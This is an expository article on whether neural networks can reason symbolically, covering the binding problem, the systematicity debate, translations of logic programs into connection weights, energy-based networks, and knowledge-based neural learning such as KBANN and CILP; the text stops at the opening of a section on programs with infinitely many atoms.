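# Symbolic reasoning and planning in neural networks, and the correspondence between networks and logic

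## What a network needs in order to reason with symbols

An artificial neural network is a collection of simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and a unit's activity depends on the weighted sum of the activity that reaches it. The network's knowledge is stored in these weights. A symbolic program instead stores expressions such as "Mary owns the book" and draws conclusions by applying rules to them based on their form, regardless of what their parts stand for. This is called symbolic reasoning. For almost as long as researchers have used networks to model the mind, they have disagreed over whether a network can reason symbolically, and whether one that does is anything more than a symbolic program on unusual hardware.

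A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole mind or agent, including its memory, perception, reasoning and action. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) surveyed 84 of these designs and asked what kind of reasoning, if any, a design can support when it stores its information in the weights between units. They found that many such designs do not address reasoning, even when their behaviour is complex. Their examples are Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART), Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), Distributed Adaptive Control (DAC), Brain-Based Devices (BBD) and BECCA, a learning architecture for robots. But a known correspondence between networks and systems of logic allows rules to be translated into weights, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos infer from this that neural mechanisms should be able to simulate symbolic reasoning.

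They name three architectures that demonstrate symbolic reasoning and planning: SHRUTI, which relies on the timing of neural firing; MicroPsi, a network with several types of link; and SASE, which learns transitions between states. They rank the Semantic Pointer Architecture (SPA), which combines compressed vectors in simulated spiking neurons, among the most successful implementations of symbolic reasoning in a neural design. They cover all four in a single paragraph, which doesn't explain how any of them works.

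### Symbolic, emergent and hybrid designs

Kotseruba and Tsotsos sort architectures into three classes. A symbolic architecture represents concepts as symbols and manipulates them with a fixed set of instructions, often if-then rules. It plans and reasons well but handles perception and changing surroundings poorly, and people have to write its initial knowledge base. An emergent architecture consists of neuron-like units working in parallel. It needs training before it is useful, and later training can damage what it learned before. Because its knowledge is spread through the network, logical inference becomes "problematic (although not impossible)". Hybrid architectures combine elements of both and are the most common class in the survey.

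In practice, these labels are applied inconsistently. Only 34 of the 84 architectures have a label from their own designers. Soar and ACT-R, probably the two best-known architectures, both mix symbolic and numerical elements, but ACT-R's designers call it hybrid and Soar's do not, and earlier surveys disagree about how to classify them. The designers of CAPS, AIS and EPIC treat numeric data as symbolic, while in SASE it counts as sub-symbolic, meaning below the level of explicit symbols. Choosing an action by probability is considered symbolic in CHREST but sub-symbolic in ACT-R.

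Kotseruba and Tsotsos used their own criterion instead of relying on self-descriptions. They counted explicit symbols and syntactic operations on them as symbolic, and everything else, including pixels, probabilities and reinforcement learning, as sub-symbolic. This makes the labels consistent, but it classifies a design by its ingredients, while its ability to apply a rule to a new case depends on its mechanism.

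### Facts, rules and variables

Suppose that John gives Mary a book. Anyone who knows what giving is can conclude that Mary now owns the book. In logical notation the fact is

gives(John, Mary, book)

and the piece of general knowledge behind the conclusion is

gives(x, y, z) → owns(y, z).

Here "gives" and "owns" are predicates, which are relations with roles to fill, called arguments. The arguments of "gives" are a giver, a recipient and an object, in that order. The letters x, y and z are variables, which can stand for anything, as long as each letter stands for the same thing throughout the rule. So whoever fills the second place of "gives" must also fill the first place of "owns".

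Both lines are Horn clauses. A Horn clause is either a fact or a rule that draws a single conclusion from conditions that must all hold. "Whoever owns a book has read it or means to read it" is not a Horn clause, because it leaves two conclusions open. Horn clauses suit mechanical reasoning because every successful match yields a definite new fact.

A program can use such clauses in two directions. Forward chaining starts from the facts. The program matches gives(x, y, z) against the stored fact, which sets x to John, y to Mary and z to the book, then copies those values into the conclusion to get owns(Mary, book). If it also has a rule that owners may sell what they own, it then concludes that Mary may sell the book. Backward chaining starts from a query, such as whether Mary owns the book. The program looks for a rule whose conclusion has the form owns(y, z), sets y to Mary and z to the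 book, and then only has to find out whether anybody gave Mary the book. It finds the answer in the stored fact, with John as the value of x.

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by working out in advance what they would lead to. If John wants Mary to own a book that is still in the shop, he can reason back from that goal. He must own the book to give it to her, and buying it would make him the owner, so he should buy it first and then give it to her. Unlike plain inference, planning must also account for actions that make old facts false. After John gives Mary the book, he no longer owns it, and a system that kept the old fact would let him give it away again.

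### The binding problem

A network with one unit each for "gives", "John", "Mary" and "book" could represent "John gives Mary a book" by switching on all four units, but "Mary gives John a book" would switch on the same four. The activity records which concepts are present but not who fills which role, so no later stage of the network can work out whether Mary or John ends up with the book. The network lacks variable binding, the temporary link between a role or variable and the thing that fills it.

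Separate units for Mary-as-recipient and Mary-as-giver would fix this for a single fact, but not for two facts at once. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), a long attack on network models of the mind by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, illustrates the problem. In their example, a network that represents both "John loves Mary" and "Bill hates Sally" has the same units active as one that represents "John loves Sally" and "Bill hates Mary", because nothing links Mary to the loving rather than the hating. Likewise, if Sue also gives Tom a pen, six units are active (two givers, two recipients and two objects), and four different pairs of gifts fit them equally well.

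Going further and giving every complete situation its own unit would require too many units. With 100 people and 1,000 objects, "gives" alone would need 9.9 million units, and the rule about ownership would become 9.9 million connections, each of which the network would have to learn separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that for language as a whole, the number of primitive units would approach the number of sentences. They cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

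A network has to bind a filler to a role in the time it takes to read a sentence, but training changes weights slowly. The network also has to hold several bindings at once without mixing them. It has to recognise Mary as the same person whether she is receiving something or giving something away. Finally, it has to apply rules that move a filler from one role to another, such as from recipient to owner, even for people who have never appeared in that role before.

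### Two challenges from the 1980s

In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), a commentary on a paper by the connectionist theorist Paul Smolensky, John McCarthy complained about what networks of the time could represent. Connectionism is the programme of explaining the mind by neural networks. McCarthy wrote that the examples he had seen suffered from a "unary or even propositional fixation". A unary predicate is a property of a single thing, such as containing a stove, and a propositional system treats each statement as an unanalysed whole.

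McCarthy criticized a network that classified rooms by properties such as having a stove. It could identify a kitchen this way, but a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, and the network had no input for a relation between rooms. He thought adding one might mean building an entirely different network and reusing nothing from the old one. He said the network lacked elaboration tolerance, the ability of a representation to take in additional phenomena.

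His second example was NETtalk, a network that had learned to turn written English into speech by adjusting 20,000 weights. An English speaker who is told that Q stands for the sound "ch" in Chinese names can use the fact at once when reading aloud, and this cannot happen by instantly readjusting thousands of synapses.

McCarthy was describing the examples he had seen and did not claim that these limits were permanent. He thought it very likely that sub-symbolic processing could describe an object's position and orientation, not just detect its presence. By 2005 the computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez, in *Fewer Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, judged that fewer of the challenges remained, though progress had been slow. A single network that handles "between" for arbitrary rooms is enough to refute the general form of the complaint.

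Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking for an explanation, so no single network could answer them. People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know only one of these sentences, but a native speaker would never know just one. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought has the same property, which they called systematicity. A symbolic system has it because the representation of a sentence literally contains representations of John, the girl and loving, and the same rule of composition can combine those parts to form the reversed sentence.

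Likewise, in inference, a single operation that turns any expression of the form "P and Q" into "P" covers every conjunction. In a network, by contrast, one node labeled "A and B" excites another labeled "A". The labels are for the reader, and changing them doesn't affect how the network runs. So nothing in the design prevents a network from inferring "P" from "P and Q and R" while failing to infer it from "P and Q".

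Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated the reply that a designer could add the second capacity wherever the first exists. They answered that this only stipulates systematicity. A theory of the mind has to supply a mechanism that enforces it, and they argued that the only known mechanism was symbolic architecture. They granted that a network can implement a Turing machine, the idealised general-purpose computer, and run a symbolic system on top of it. But the network would then be a theory of how the brain implements thought, and the theory of thought would still be symbolic. A connectionist therefore either leaves systematicity unexplained or explains it with the symbols that connectionism was supposed to replace.

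A network that implements a symbolic system is a defeat for somebody hoping to do without symbols in psychology, but a success for somebody asking whether a system of weights can reason with rules and variables. The argument also proves somewhat less than it seems to. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) defend it in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, but they concede that one can write a symbolic grammar in which a certain name may appear only as the subject. Such a system would be as unsystematic as any network. Symbols make systematicity the default but don't guarantee it, and the right architecture or training could conceivably do the same for a network.

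### Expressible, built, learned

The claim that a neural network can reason symbolically can mean three things. The first is that the reasoning is expressible, so some setting of the weights would make a network carry it out. The evidence for this is a proof. The second is that somebody has built such a network by hand, choosing the connections so that the rule about giving leads to the right owner. The evidence for this is a model that runs, using knowledge the designer supplied. The third is that a network has learned to reason, with weights that came from training on examples and results that hold up on new cases. Building or training such a network shows that the reasoning is expressible, but a proof of expressibility doesn't show that anyone has built one or that one has learned to reason.

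In *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017) reviewed the theoretical results and concluded that symbolic and neural systems can compute the same things. Almost all of those results, however, prove only that a counterpart exists and give no method for finding it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos's inference from the correspondence with logic also concerns only what should be possible, so the four architectures they name count as separate evidence.

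Learning is the hardest of the three to establish, because a network may give right answers without having learned a rule. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with just four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system that stores the four sentences as a list would behave perfectly systematically without representing a, b or R separately.

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a series of small invented languages. In each, some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations on them, such as repeating a disc three times. From a few examples, the network had to interpret a new combination of words, including one it had seen only on its own. Lake and Baroni presented the result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the model and found that it struggled with rules even slightly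 outside its training range and behaved unsystematically on many problems inside it. Their findings count heavily against that model but are weaker evidence about large language models, which have much broader training.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, take the opposite view on those points. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data, and the researchers see little sign in current models of the piecemeal competence that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn. They admit that a misspelling or a change of capitals can still alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly, but add that people are also imperfect at rule-like reasoning and let their knowledge of the world distort their judgement of whether an argument is valid.

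All of this evidence is behavioural, and Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even good behavioural evidence cannot settle the matter. Griffiths and colleagues partly agree. They say that whether such a network implements a symbolic system, does something entirely different or falls somewhere in between is a question about its internal mechanism, and they expect the answer to be somewhere in between.

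## Translating a logic program into connection weights

Kotseruba and Tsotsos take their correspondence between networks and logic from *Neural Networks and Logical Reasoning Systems* (2001), a short paper by Martins and Vilela Mendes that first circulated in 1998. Martins and Vilela Mendes wanted a dictionary for translating between networks and logic programs, not just a proof that the two can compute the same things. They wanted this partly because chips can run networks in parallel, and it was less clear how to do the same for symbolic programs.

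Their dictionary covers Horn clauses written in a subset of Prolog, a programming language based on logic.

| In the logic program | In the network |
|---|---|
| Constant | Node |
| Predicate with n arguments | Node with n-th-order synapses |
| Fact | Weight of 1 |
| Rule | Inequality between weights |
| Forward chaining | Gradient descent on the weights |
| Query | Activation of nodes, or a query tensor |

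### From clauses to inequalities

Each constant and each predicate gets a node, whose output is 0 or 1. An ordinary weight multiplies the activity of one sending node. The weight of a second-order synapse multiplies the product of the activities of an ordered pair of nodes, so it has an effect only when both are on. A predicate with two arguments has one such weight for every ordered pair of constants, a predicate with three arguments has a third-order weight for every ordered triple, and so on. These synapses are unusual, but Martins and Vilela Mendes point out that a small group of neurons with ordinary connections could do the same thing.

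Their worked example has four constants, a, b, c and d, and three facts:

f(b, c), m(a, c), m(d, a)

It also has three rules:

m(x, y) → p(x, y)

f(x, y) → p(x, y)

p(x, y) and p(y, z) → g(x, z)

The letters fit "father", "mother", "parent" and "grandparent". On that reading, b is the father of c, a is the mother of c, and d is the mother of a, so d should be a grandparent of c.

Let Wm(a, c) stand for the weight from the pair (a, c) to the node m. The facts set Wf(b, c), Wm(a, c) and Wm(d, a) to 1, and the other 29 weights of f and m are 0. The rules become constraints on the weights of p and g, which have to hold for every choice of x, y and z:

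Wp(x, y) ≥ Wm(x, y)

Wp(x, y) ≥ Wf(x, y)

Wg(x, z) ≥ Wp(x, y) × Wp(y, z)

When all weights are 0 or 1, the product is 1 only if both conditions hold, so multiplication is equivalent to "and". Like the rule itself, the inequality fails exactly when the conditions are true and the conclusion is false.

### Forward chaining as gradient descent

To find weights that satisfy the constraints, Martins and Vilela Mendes define a potential, a single number that measures how badly the current weights violate the rules:

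V = ½ Σ χ(Wm(x, y) − Wp(x, y)) + ½ Σ χ(Wf(x, y) − Wp(x, y)) + ½ Σ χ(Wp(x, y) × Wp(y, z) − Wg(x, z))

The function χ squares a positive number and turns a negative one into 0, so a conclusion that falls short of its conditions adds to V, while one that exceeds them costs nothing. The sums run over all choices of constants, which makes 16 + 16 + 64 = 96 terms. The weights of f and m stay frozen. The 32 weights of p and g change by gradient descent, which means that each moves in the direction that reduces V:

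dWp(x, y)/dt = −∂V/∂Wp(x, y), and likewise for Wg.

Suppose these 32 weights start at 0. The three facts exceed the matching parent weights, so Wp(b, c), Wp(a, c) and Wp(d, a) begin to rise. The product Wp(d, a) × Wp(a, c) then exceeds Wg(d, c), so that weight rises too. All four approach 1, and the other 28 stay at 0. The network has derived g(d, c), which means that d is a grandparent of c. The three facts imply no other grandparent relation.

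A second example is about reaching people by telephone. Under one rule, a visitor is wherever the person they are visiting is. Under another, the number for reaching someone is the phone number of the home where they are. Coleman is visiting Wagner, Wagner is at Gordon's, and Gordon's number is 100002. The descent adds three weights of 1, for the conclusions that Coleman is at Gordon's, that 100002 reaches Coleman, and that 100002 reaches Wagner.

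The result depends on where the descent starts. If every weight of p and g starts at 1, all the inequalities hold and V is 0, so the weights don't change, and a, b, c and d all remain grandparents of one another and of themselves. Similarly, a grandparent weight that starts at 0.3 with no facts to support it stays at 0.3. A logic program entails only the smallest set of conclusions that satisfies its rules. Other sets also satisfy the constraints, but descent from zero finds the smallest one.

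Because χ ignores conclusions that are too strong, the network also can't withdraw them. If somebody deletes the fact m(a, c) after the descent has finished, Wp(a, c) and Wg(d, c) still satisfy every inequality and remain at 1. The only remedy is to reset the derived weights and run the descent again, which is a serious drawback for planning, though only a nuisance for a family tree.

### Asking the network a question

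For a query without variables, such as whether g(a, b) holds, Martins and Vilela Mendes switch on the nodes a and b and check whether g lights up. Their formula for the activity of a two-argument node, here m, amounts to

xm = θ(Σ Wm(i, j) × xi × xj + ym)

where xi is the activity of node i, the sum runs over all pairs i and j, and ym is an outside input that is 0 unless the query involves m itself. The function θ gives 1 if the total reaches the node's threshold and 0 if it doesn't.

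This procedure loses the order of the arguments. For example, the query m(c, a) means "is c the mother of a?" With c and a switched on, the sum includes Wm(c, a), which is 0, but also Wm(a, c), which is 1. So m becomes active and the answer is yes, although a is the mother and c is the child.

Queries with several parts can get wrong answers even when every argument is in a plausible place. Suppose b is the father of c and a is the mother, and the query is whether a is the father and b the mother, written f(a, c) and m(b, c). Both statements are false, but switching on a, b and c activates f, because b is the father, and m, because a is the mother. Martins and Vilela Mendes count this simultaneous activity as a yes. The error is another instance of the binding problem.

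The weights themselves do keep the order, since Wm(a, c) and Wm(c, a) are separate numbers. Somebody who looks up Wm(c, a) directly finds 0, the right answer. Martins and Vilela Mendes handle queries with variables in this way. To find an x such that m(d, x) and p(x, c), they multiply weights:

α(x) = Wm(d, x) × Wp(x, c)

Only α(a) is 1, so the answer is a. With more variables, α becomes a table with more dimensions, called a query tensor. A second gradient descent can also compute α by minimizing the squared difference between α(x) and the product. This only loosely resembles backward chaining, to which Martins and Vilela Mendes compare it, because the procedure never searches for a rule whose conclusion matches the query, and α is correct only if the forward descent has already computed Wp(a, c).

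Looking up weights doesn't work for statements inside other statements, which the dictionary also allows. Suppose that Smith believes Wagner is at Gordon's. The network records this as a weight of 1 from the pair (Smith, "at") to the node "believes", so it stores that Smith believes a statement about where somebody is, but not which statement. A query about whom Smith believes to be at Gordon's multiplies that weight by the weights for who is actually there, and returns both Wagner and Coleman. If Smith's belief were false, the query would return nobody.

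### The size of the network

With N constants, a predicate with n arguments needs Nⁿ weights. The family example needs 16 for each of its four predicates, 64 in all, seven of which end up at 1. For 100 people and 1,000 objects, "gives" needs 1,100³ weights, or about 1.3 billion, because the dictionary doesn't distinguish people from objects. The translation avoids an explosion in the number of nodes by using one for the predicate instead of one for each possible act of giving, but the number of weights explodes instead.

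The number of rules grows in the same way, since the potential has a term for every way of filling in the variables. Logicians call this substitution "grounding". According to *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025), grounding can produce exponentially many formulas, whereas some theorem provers fill in only the cases a query needs.

Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, gives a more compact version of the same idea. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions, and a relation is a tensor of 0s and 1s. A rule then becomes a sum of products followed by a step function H, which turns any positive number into 1. For grandparents this gives

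Wg(x, z) = H(Σ Wp(x, y) × Wp(y, z))

with the sum running over y. This is an equation and not an inequality, so the parent weights fix the grandparent weights completely, and one matrix multiplication replaces the descent. Domingos notes that most entries in such tables are 0, so a list of the cases that hold is a much smaller way to store them. The saving typically grows exponentially with the number of arguments. For large tables, in other words, the economical format is the list of facts from which the translation began.

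Shah and Zadrozny (2026), in *Implementing Tensor Logic*, ran this method on the family relations in the Bible. Their table for "parent" has 1,972 rows and columns, or nearly 3.9 million entries, of which 1,727 are 1. They applied the rule that an ancestor of somebody's parent is also that person's ancestor until it added no new relations. This took 74 rounds and 163 seconds on a high-end graphics processor and produced 33,945 ancestor relations, which fill less than 1% of the table.

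The ancestor rule is recursive, with "ancestor" on both sides of the equation, so the starting point matters again. Sato (2016), in *A Linear Algebraic Approach to Datalog Evaluation*, observes that a matrix full of 1s can solve an equation of this type, and starts from a matrix of 0s to reach the smallest solution. Sato also avoids the repeated rounds by multiplying the right-hand side by a small enough positive number, which turns the problem into a linear equation that a single matrix inversion solves. Every entry above 0 in the result marks a pair for which the relation holds. The computation time grows roughly with N³. In Sato's experiments, this method ran 10 to 10,000 times faster than symbolic systems when the data were not sparse. It is better suited to densely connected data than to family trees, which are very sparse.

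### Negation, alternatives and uncertainty

Martins and Vilela Mendes regard the restriction to Horn clauses as a serious limitation. Horn clauses can't handle negation well, especially when the database is incomplete. In the family example, every weight Wf(x, a) is 0, which might mean that a has no father or that the database doesn't record one. In the telephone example, Gordon's own number is in the database, but no number reaches him because no fact places him at home.

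Rules with alternative conclusions, such as "a parent's parent is a grandmother or a grandfather", cause a different problem. Martins and Vilela Mendes suggest requiring the two conclusion weights to add up to at least the product of the conditions, but they admit that they don't know an elegant way to make the network reason through the cases. Gradient descent on that inequality wouldn't achieve this, because it would raise both weights from 0 at the same rate and stop at ½ each, which commits the network to neither conclusion.

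They were more optimistic about uncertainty, writing that letting activities and weights take any value between 0 and 1 "does not seem to raise any special difficulties". They noticed that their network would then represent "and" by multiplication, whereas fuzzy logic, the logic of partial truth, often uses the smaller of the two values. For example, if a statement is true to degree 0.5, joining it to itself with "and" gives 0.25 under multiplication but 0.5 under the minimum.

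Gradient descent causes a bigger problem, because it can repair a violated rule by changing either its premises or its conclusion. Suppose the two parent weights in the grandparent rule start at 1, with no frozen facts to keep them there, and the grandparent weight starts at 0. Descent raises the grandparent weight to about 0.43 but also lowers the parent weights to about 0.65, so it satisfies the rule partly by weakening the evidence. In the original example, the frozen facts pull the parent weights back to 1, but nothing does this when the evidence is uncertain.

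van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, studied the general problem in systems that use fuzzy rules to help train a neural network. They found many of the standard operators "highly unsuitable" for gradient descent, and a strong imbalance between the pressure on a rule's conditions and the pressure on its conclusion. The combinations that improved learning most no longer obeyed the usual laws of logic. Martins and Vilela Mendes were right that a network can easily hold values between 0 and 1, but the difficulties appear once gradient descent has to reason with them.

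### Rules supplied, not learned

Like training, the descent adjusts weights to reduce an error, but the error comes from rules that the designer wrote into the potential, and the only data are the stated facts. The finished weights contain the conclusion g(d, c) but not the rule used to derive it. If a fifth person joins the family, the designer has to extend the sums in V and run the descent again. The paper shows that a network can express Horn-clause reasoning over a fixed set of constants and explains how to build one, but offers no evidence that a network could discover the rules. It also gives no method for recovering rules from finished weights, although Martins and Vilela Mendes hoped for a dictionary that would work in both directions.

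Shah and Zadrozny added some learning to the tensor version. They trained a model on 245 pairs of capitals and countries and 245 pairs of countries and regions, representing each place as a list of 64 numbers and each relation as a matrix. The training data never linked a capital to a continent, but multiplying a capital's numbers by both matrices in turn gave the right continent for all seven cities they tried. They also tested 1,000 two-step questions on a general knowledge graph with 14,541 entities, after removing the direct links for those questions. The right answer ranked first 24% of the time. In both experiments the model learned the relations from examples, but Shah and Zadrozny supplied the rule by choosing which matrices to multiply and in what order.

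## Networks that compute what a set of rules entails

Martins and Vilela Mendes stored conclusions in a network's weights, so the weights have to change whenever the facts do. An older family of networks stores the rules in the weights and the conclusions in the activity of the units. While the network runs, the weights stay fixed and the activity changes until it represents what follows from the rules.

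### Threshold units as logic gates

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron, now known as a threshold unit. It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 2, the unit computes "and". Lowering the threshold to 1 makes it compute "or". A unit with a single input, a weight of −1 and a threshold of 0 computes "not".

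These gates are enough to build any finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads its input. Bader and Hitzler, in *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, give the example of a machine with two states, q0 and q1, that reads the letters a and b. Its next state is q1 if it is in q1 and reads an a, or if it is in q0 and reads a b. The network has one "and" unit for each of these cases, and both feed an "or" unit that stands for q1 at the next step.

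Conversely, a fixed network of n threshold units is itself a finite-state machine, because it has only 2ⁿ possible states and its next state depends only on the current one and the input. It therefore can't do tasks that require counting without an upper limit, such as checking whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long expression balance.

### Applying every rule at once

In 1994 Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke used threshold units to run logic programs. Their method is for propositional programs, whose rules contain no variables. Take this program:

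a

b if a

c if a and b

The letters are atoms, which are statements that are simply true or false, such as "Mary owns the book". Hölldobler and Kalinke's network doesn't copy the rules one by one as a programmer would read them. It computes a function called the immediate consequence operator, T. Given a set I of atoms that are currently true, T returns every atom that some rule supports in a single step:

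T(I) = {A : the program contains a rule "A if B₁ and … and Bₖ" with B₁, …, Bₖ all in I}

A fact has no conditions, so T always returns it. Starting from the empty set, repeated use of T gives

T(∅) = {a}

T({a}) = {a, b}

T({a, b}) = {a, b, c}

T({a, b, c}) = {a, b, c}

The last set is a fixed point, meaning that T leaves it unchanged. For Horn clauses, this procedure always ends at the smallest fixed point, which contains exactly the atoms that the program entails. Each round before the fixed point adds at least one atom, so a program with n atoms needs at most n rounds.

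The network has three layers. The input and output layers each have one unit per atom, and the hidden layer between them has one unit per rule. All weights are 1, and the following thresholds work:

| Unit | Receives input from | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit for the fact a | Nothing | 0 |
| Hidden unit for "b if a" | Input a | 1 |
| Hidden unit for "c if a and b" | Inputs a and b | 2 |
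| Each output unit | Hidden units of the rules that conclude it | 1 |

Each hidden unit computes the "and" of its rule's conditions, and each output unit computes the "or" of all the rules that could establish its atom. One pass through the layers applies T once. Each output unit then feeds back to the matching input unit to start the next pass. If all the inputs are off at first, the fact's hidden unit still fires, because its sum of 0 reaches its threshold of 0. This turns on output a. The second pass adds b and the third adds c, after which nothing changes.

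Unlike the gradient descent of Martins and Vilela Mendes, this network can withdraw a conclusion. If we remove the hidden unit for the fact a while all three atoms are on, the next pass switches off a, which has lost its support, and the pass after that switches off b and c. But this doesn't work for circular rules. With only the rules "a if b" and "b if a", two atoms that are both on keep each other on indefinitely, and if only one is on, they alternate between on and off. Starting with all atoms off avoids both problems. With negated conditions, the network can fail to settle from any starting state. For example, the rule "a if not a" switches a on and off forever because its operator has no fixed point.

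Bader and Hitzler report that three layers are enough for any propositional program and that two are not. The running example could do without its hidden layer, because no atom in it is the conclusion of more than one rule. The trouble starts with a pair of rules like these:

p if q and r

p if s and t

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022) use an example of this form in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* to explain why KBANN, a later system, needs hidden units. If q, r, s and t connected directly to p, their weights would have to satisfy w(q) + w(r) ≥ θ and w(s) + w(t) ≥ θ, where θ is the threshold of p. The four weights would then add up to at least 2θ. But p must stay off when only q and s are on, and also when only r and t are on, so the same four weights would have to add up to less than 2θ.

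The hidden layer grows only in proportion to the number of rules, but the rules can't contain variables, so a designer has to ground them first. The network therefore avoids the binding problem only by having a separate unit for each possible binding, and a single rule about ownership can again require millions of units.

### Conclusions as states of low energy

A network can also reach its conclusions by reducing an energy, a number assigned to each possible state of the network. In a Hopfield network, threshold units have symmetric connections, meaning the weight between two units is the same in both directions, and the units update one at a time. No update can raise the energy, and the network eventually settles in a state where changing any single unit would not lower the energy.

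In 1995 Gadi Pinkas connected these networks with penalty logic, which gives each sentence a penalty reflecting the confidence in it. The total penalty of an assignment of true and false to the atoms is the sum of the penalties of the sentences it violates, and the assignments with the smallest total are the models. A contradictory set of sentences therefore still has models, whereas in classical logic it has none. As Odense and d'Avila Garcez explain, Pinkas proved that the energy of any Hopfield network matches the penalties of some set of sentences, and that any set of sentences has a matching network, possibly with hidden units.

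Suppose that a lamp is on exactly when its switch is on, with confidence 2, and that the switch is on, with confidence 1. Let s and l be 1 when the switch and the lamp are on, and 0 when they are off. The total penalty is

E = 1 + s + 2l − 4sl

A Hopfield network with this energy has a weight of 4 between its two units, a threshold of 1 for the switch and a threshold of 2 for the lamp. The energy is 0 with both on, 1 with both off, 2 with only the switch on and 3 with only the lamp on. The right answer is that both are on, but a network that starts with both off stays in that local minimum, because turning on either one alone would raise the energy. This is why Odense and d'Avila Garcez say that a Hopfield network encodes its sentences only if it always reaches the lowest possible energy.

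Random updates can free the network from such a trap. In a Boltzmann machine, a unit sometimes changes in a way that raises the energy, and over time each state occurs with a probability proportional to e^(−E/τ), where τ is a temperature that controls the randomness. At τ = 1, the lamp network spends 64% of its time in the correct state and 24% in the trap. At τ = 0.25, it spends 98% of its time in the correct state. Gradually lowering the temperature, which is called simulated annealing, can guarantee that the network reaches the minimum. Logical Boltzmann Machines, which Son Tran and d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2021, encode logical formulas in the energy of such networks.

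Horn clauses fit the scheme too. The program for a, b and c could have the energy

E = 3(1 − a) + 2a(1 − b) + ab(1 − c)

which is 0 only when all three atoms are true. With these confidences, every other state has a single change that lowers the energy, so there is no trap. If all three confidences were 1, every state except the right one would have an energy of exactly 1, and nothing would steer the network towards the answer until it was one change away. The last term also multiplies three atoms together, which ordinary connections can't do. It needs a third-order connection, like those in Martins and Vilela Mendes's network, or a hidden unit.

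Each minimum is an assignment consistent with the rules, but the rules may not entail the atoms that are true in it. Without the fact a, for example, the two remaining rules entail none of the three atoms, yet they have five minima, including one in which all three are true. The entailed atoms are those that are true in every minimum. The consequence-operator network finds them directly when it starts with all its units off.

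### Starting from rules and learning from examples

Hölldobler and Kalinke's network doesn't learn. Its threshold units jump from 0 to 1, so a slight change in a weight usually has no effect on the output and gives a learning algorithm no indication of which way to adjust it. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik's KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks, 1994) and d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha's CILP (Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming, 1999) avoid this problem by using units whose output changes smoothly. Both translate rules into starting weights, then train the network by backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting weights to reduce errors on examples.

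A smooth unit can closely approximate a logic gate. Suppose a rule has two conditions, each with a weight of 10, and the unit has a threshold of 15. If both conditions hold, the sum exceeds the threshold by 5, and the S-shaped logistic function turns this into an output of 0.993. If only one holds, the output is 0.007. Small changes to the weights change the output slightly, so training can revise the rule.

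KBANN arranges its units in several layers that follow the chain of rules, and works only for acyclic programs, in which no atom depends on itself. CILP uses a single hidden layer with one unit per rule and feeds its outputs back to its inputs, so it can also handle cycles and negated conditions, provided that applying T repeatedly reaches a fixed point. Its units have activities between −1 and 1. An atom counts as true if its unit's activity is above a positive cutoff, false if it is below the negative of that cutoff, and unknown otherwise.

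In 1990 Towell, Shavlik and Michiel Noordewier tested KBANN on promoters, stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. They had 106 sequences from the bacterium *E. coli*, half of them promoters, and a set of rules from the biological literature. They trained the network on 105 sequences, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every sequence. KBANN made 4 mistakes, an ordinary network trained by backpropagation made 8, and ID3, a program that learns decision trees, made 19. KBANN and the ordinary network differed by only four sequences, so this one test is modest evidence of an advantage. Besold and colleagues conclude from a wider range of work that combining prior knowledge with learning has outperformed purely symbolic and purely neural systems, especially on noisy real-world data.

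d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, offer a simple account of why correct rules should help. Many different ways of classifying new cases fit the same training examples, and training ends up at one of them. Suppose that 40% of training runs would end at a classification that violates the rules. If adding the rules eliminates those and leaves the proportions among the rest unchanged, the chance of reaching the correct one rises by two thirds. They acknowledge that the second condition may fail, because extra knowledge can change the course of training in unpredictable ways, and may even make the correct classification harder to find.

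Training may also erase the rules, because backpropagation can change any weight, including those that encode a correct rule. D'Avila Garcez and Odense say that there is no mathematical guarantee against this. Recovering rules from the network is therefore a separate task, called rule extraction. It completes a cycle in which people put rules into a network, train it, run it, and translate what it has learned into rules that they can check and reuse.

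For a single threshold unit, rule extraction can be exact. Suppose inputs p, q and r have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the threshold is 4. The unit fires for p and q (total 5) and for p and r (total 4), but not for q and r (total 3). Two rules therefore describe when it fires, "if p and q" and "if p and r". But a unit with 20 equally weighted inputs that fires whenever at least ten are on needs 184,756 such rules, one for every choice of ten inputs. That list would be correct, but it would obscure the simple pattern. With smooth units, extraction also has to round intermediate values to true or false, so the rules may only approximate what the network does.

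### Programs with infinitely many atoms

A program with variables has a finite set of atoms if it refers to a finite set of things. Many programs don't. Consider two clauses that define the even numbers:

even(0)

even(n + 2) if even(n)

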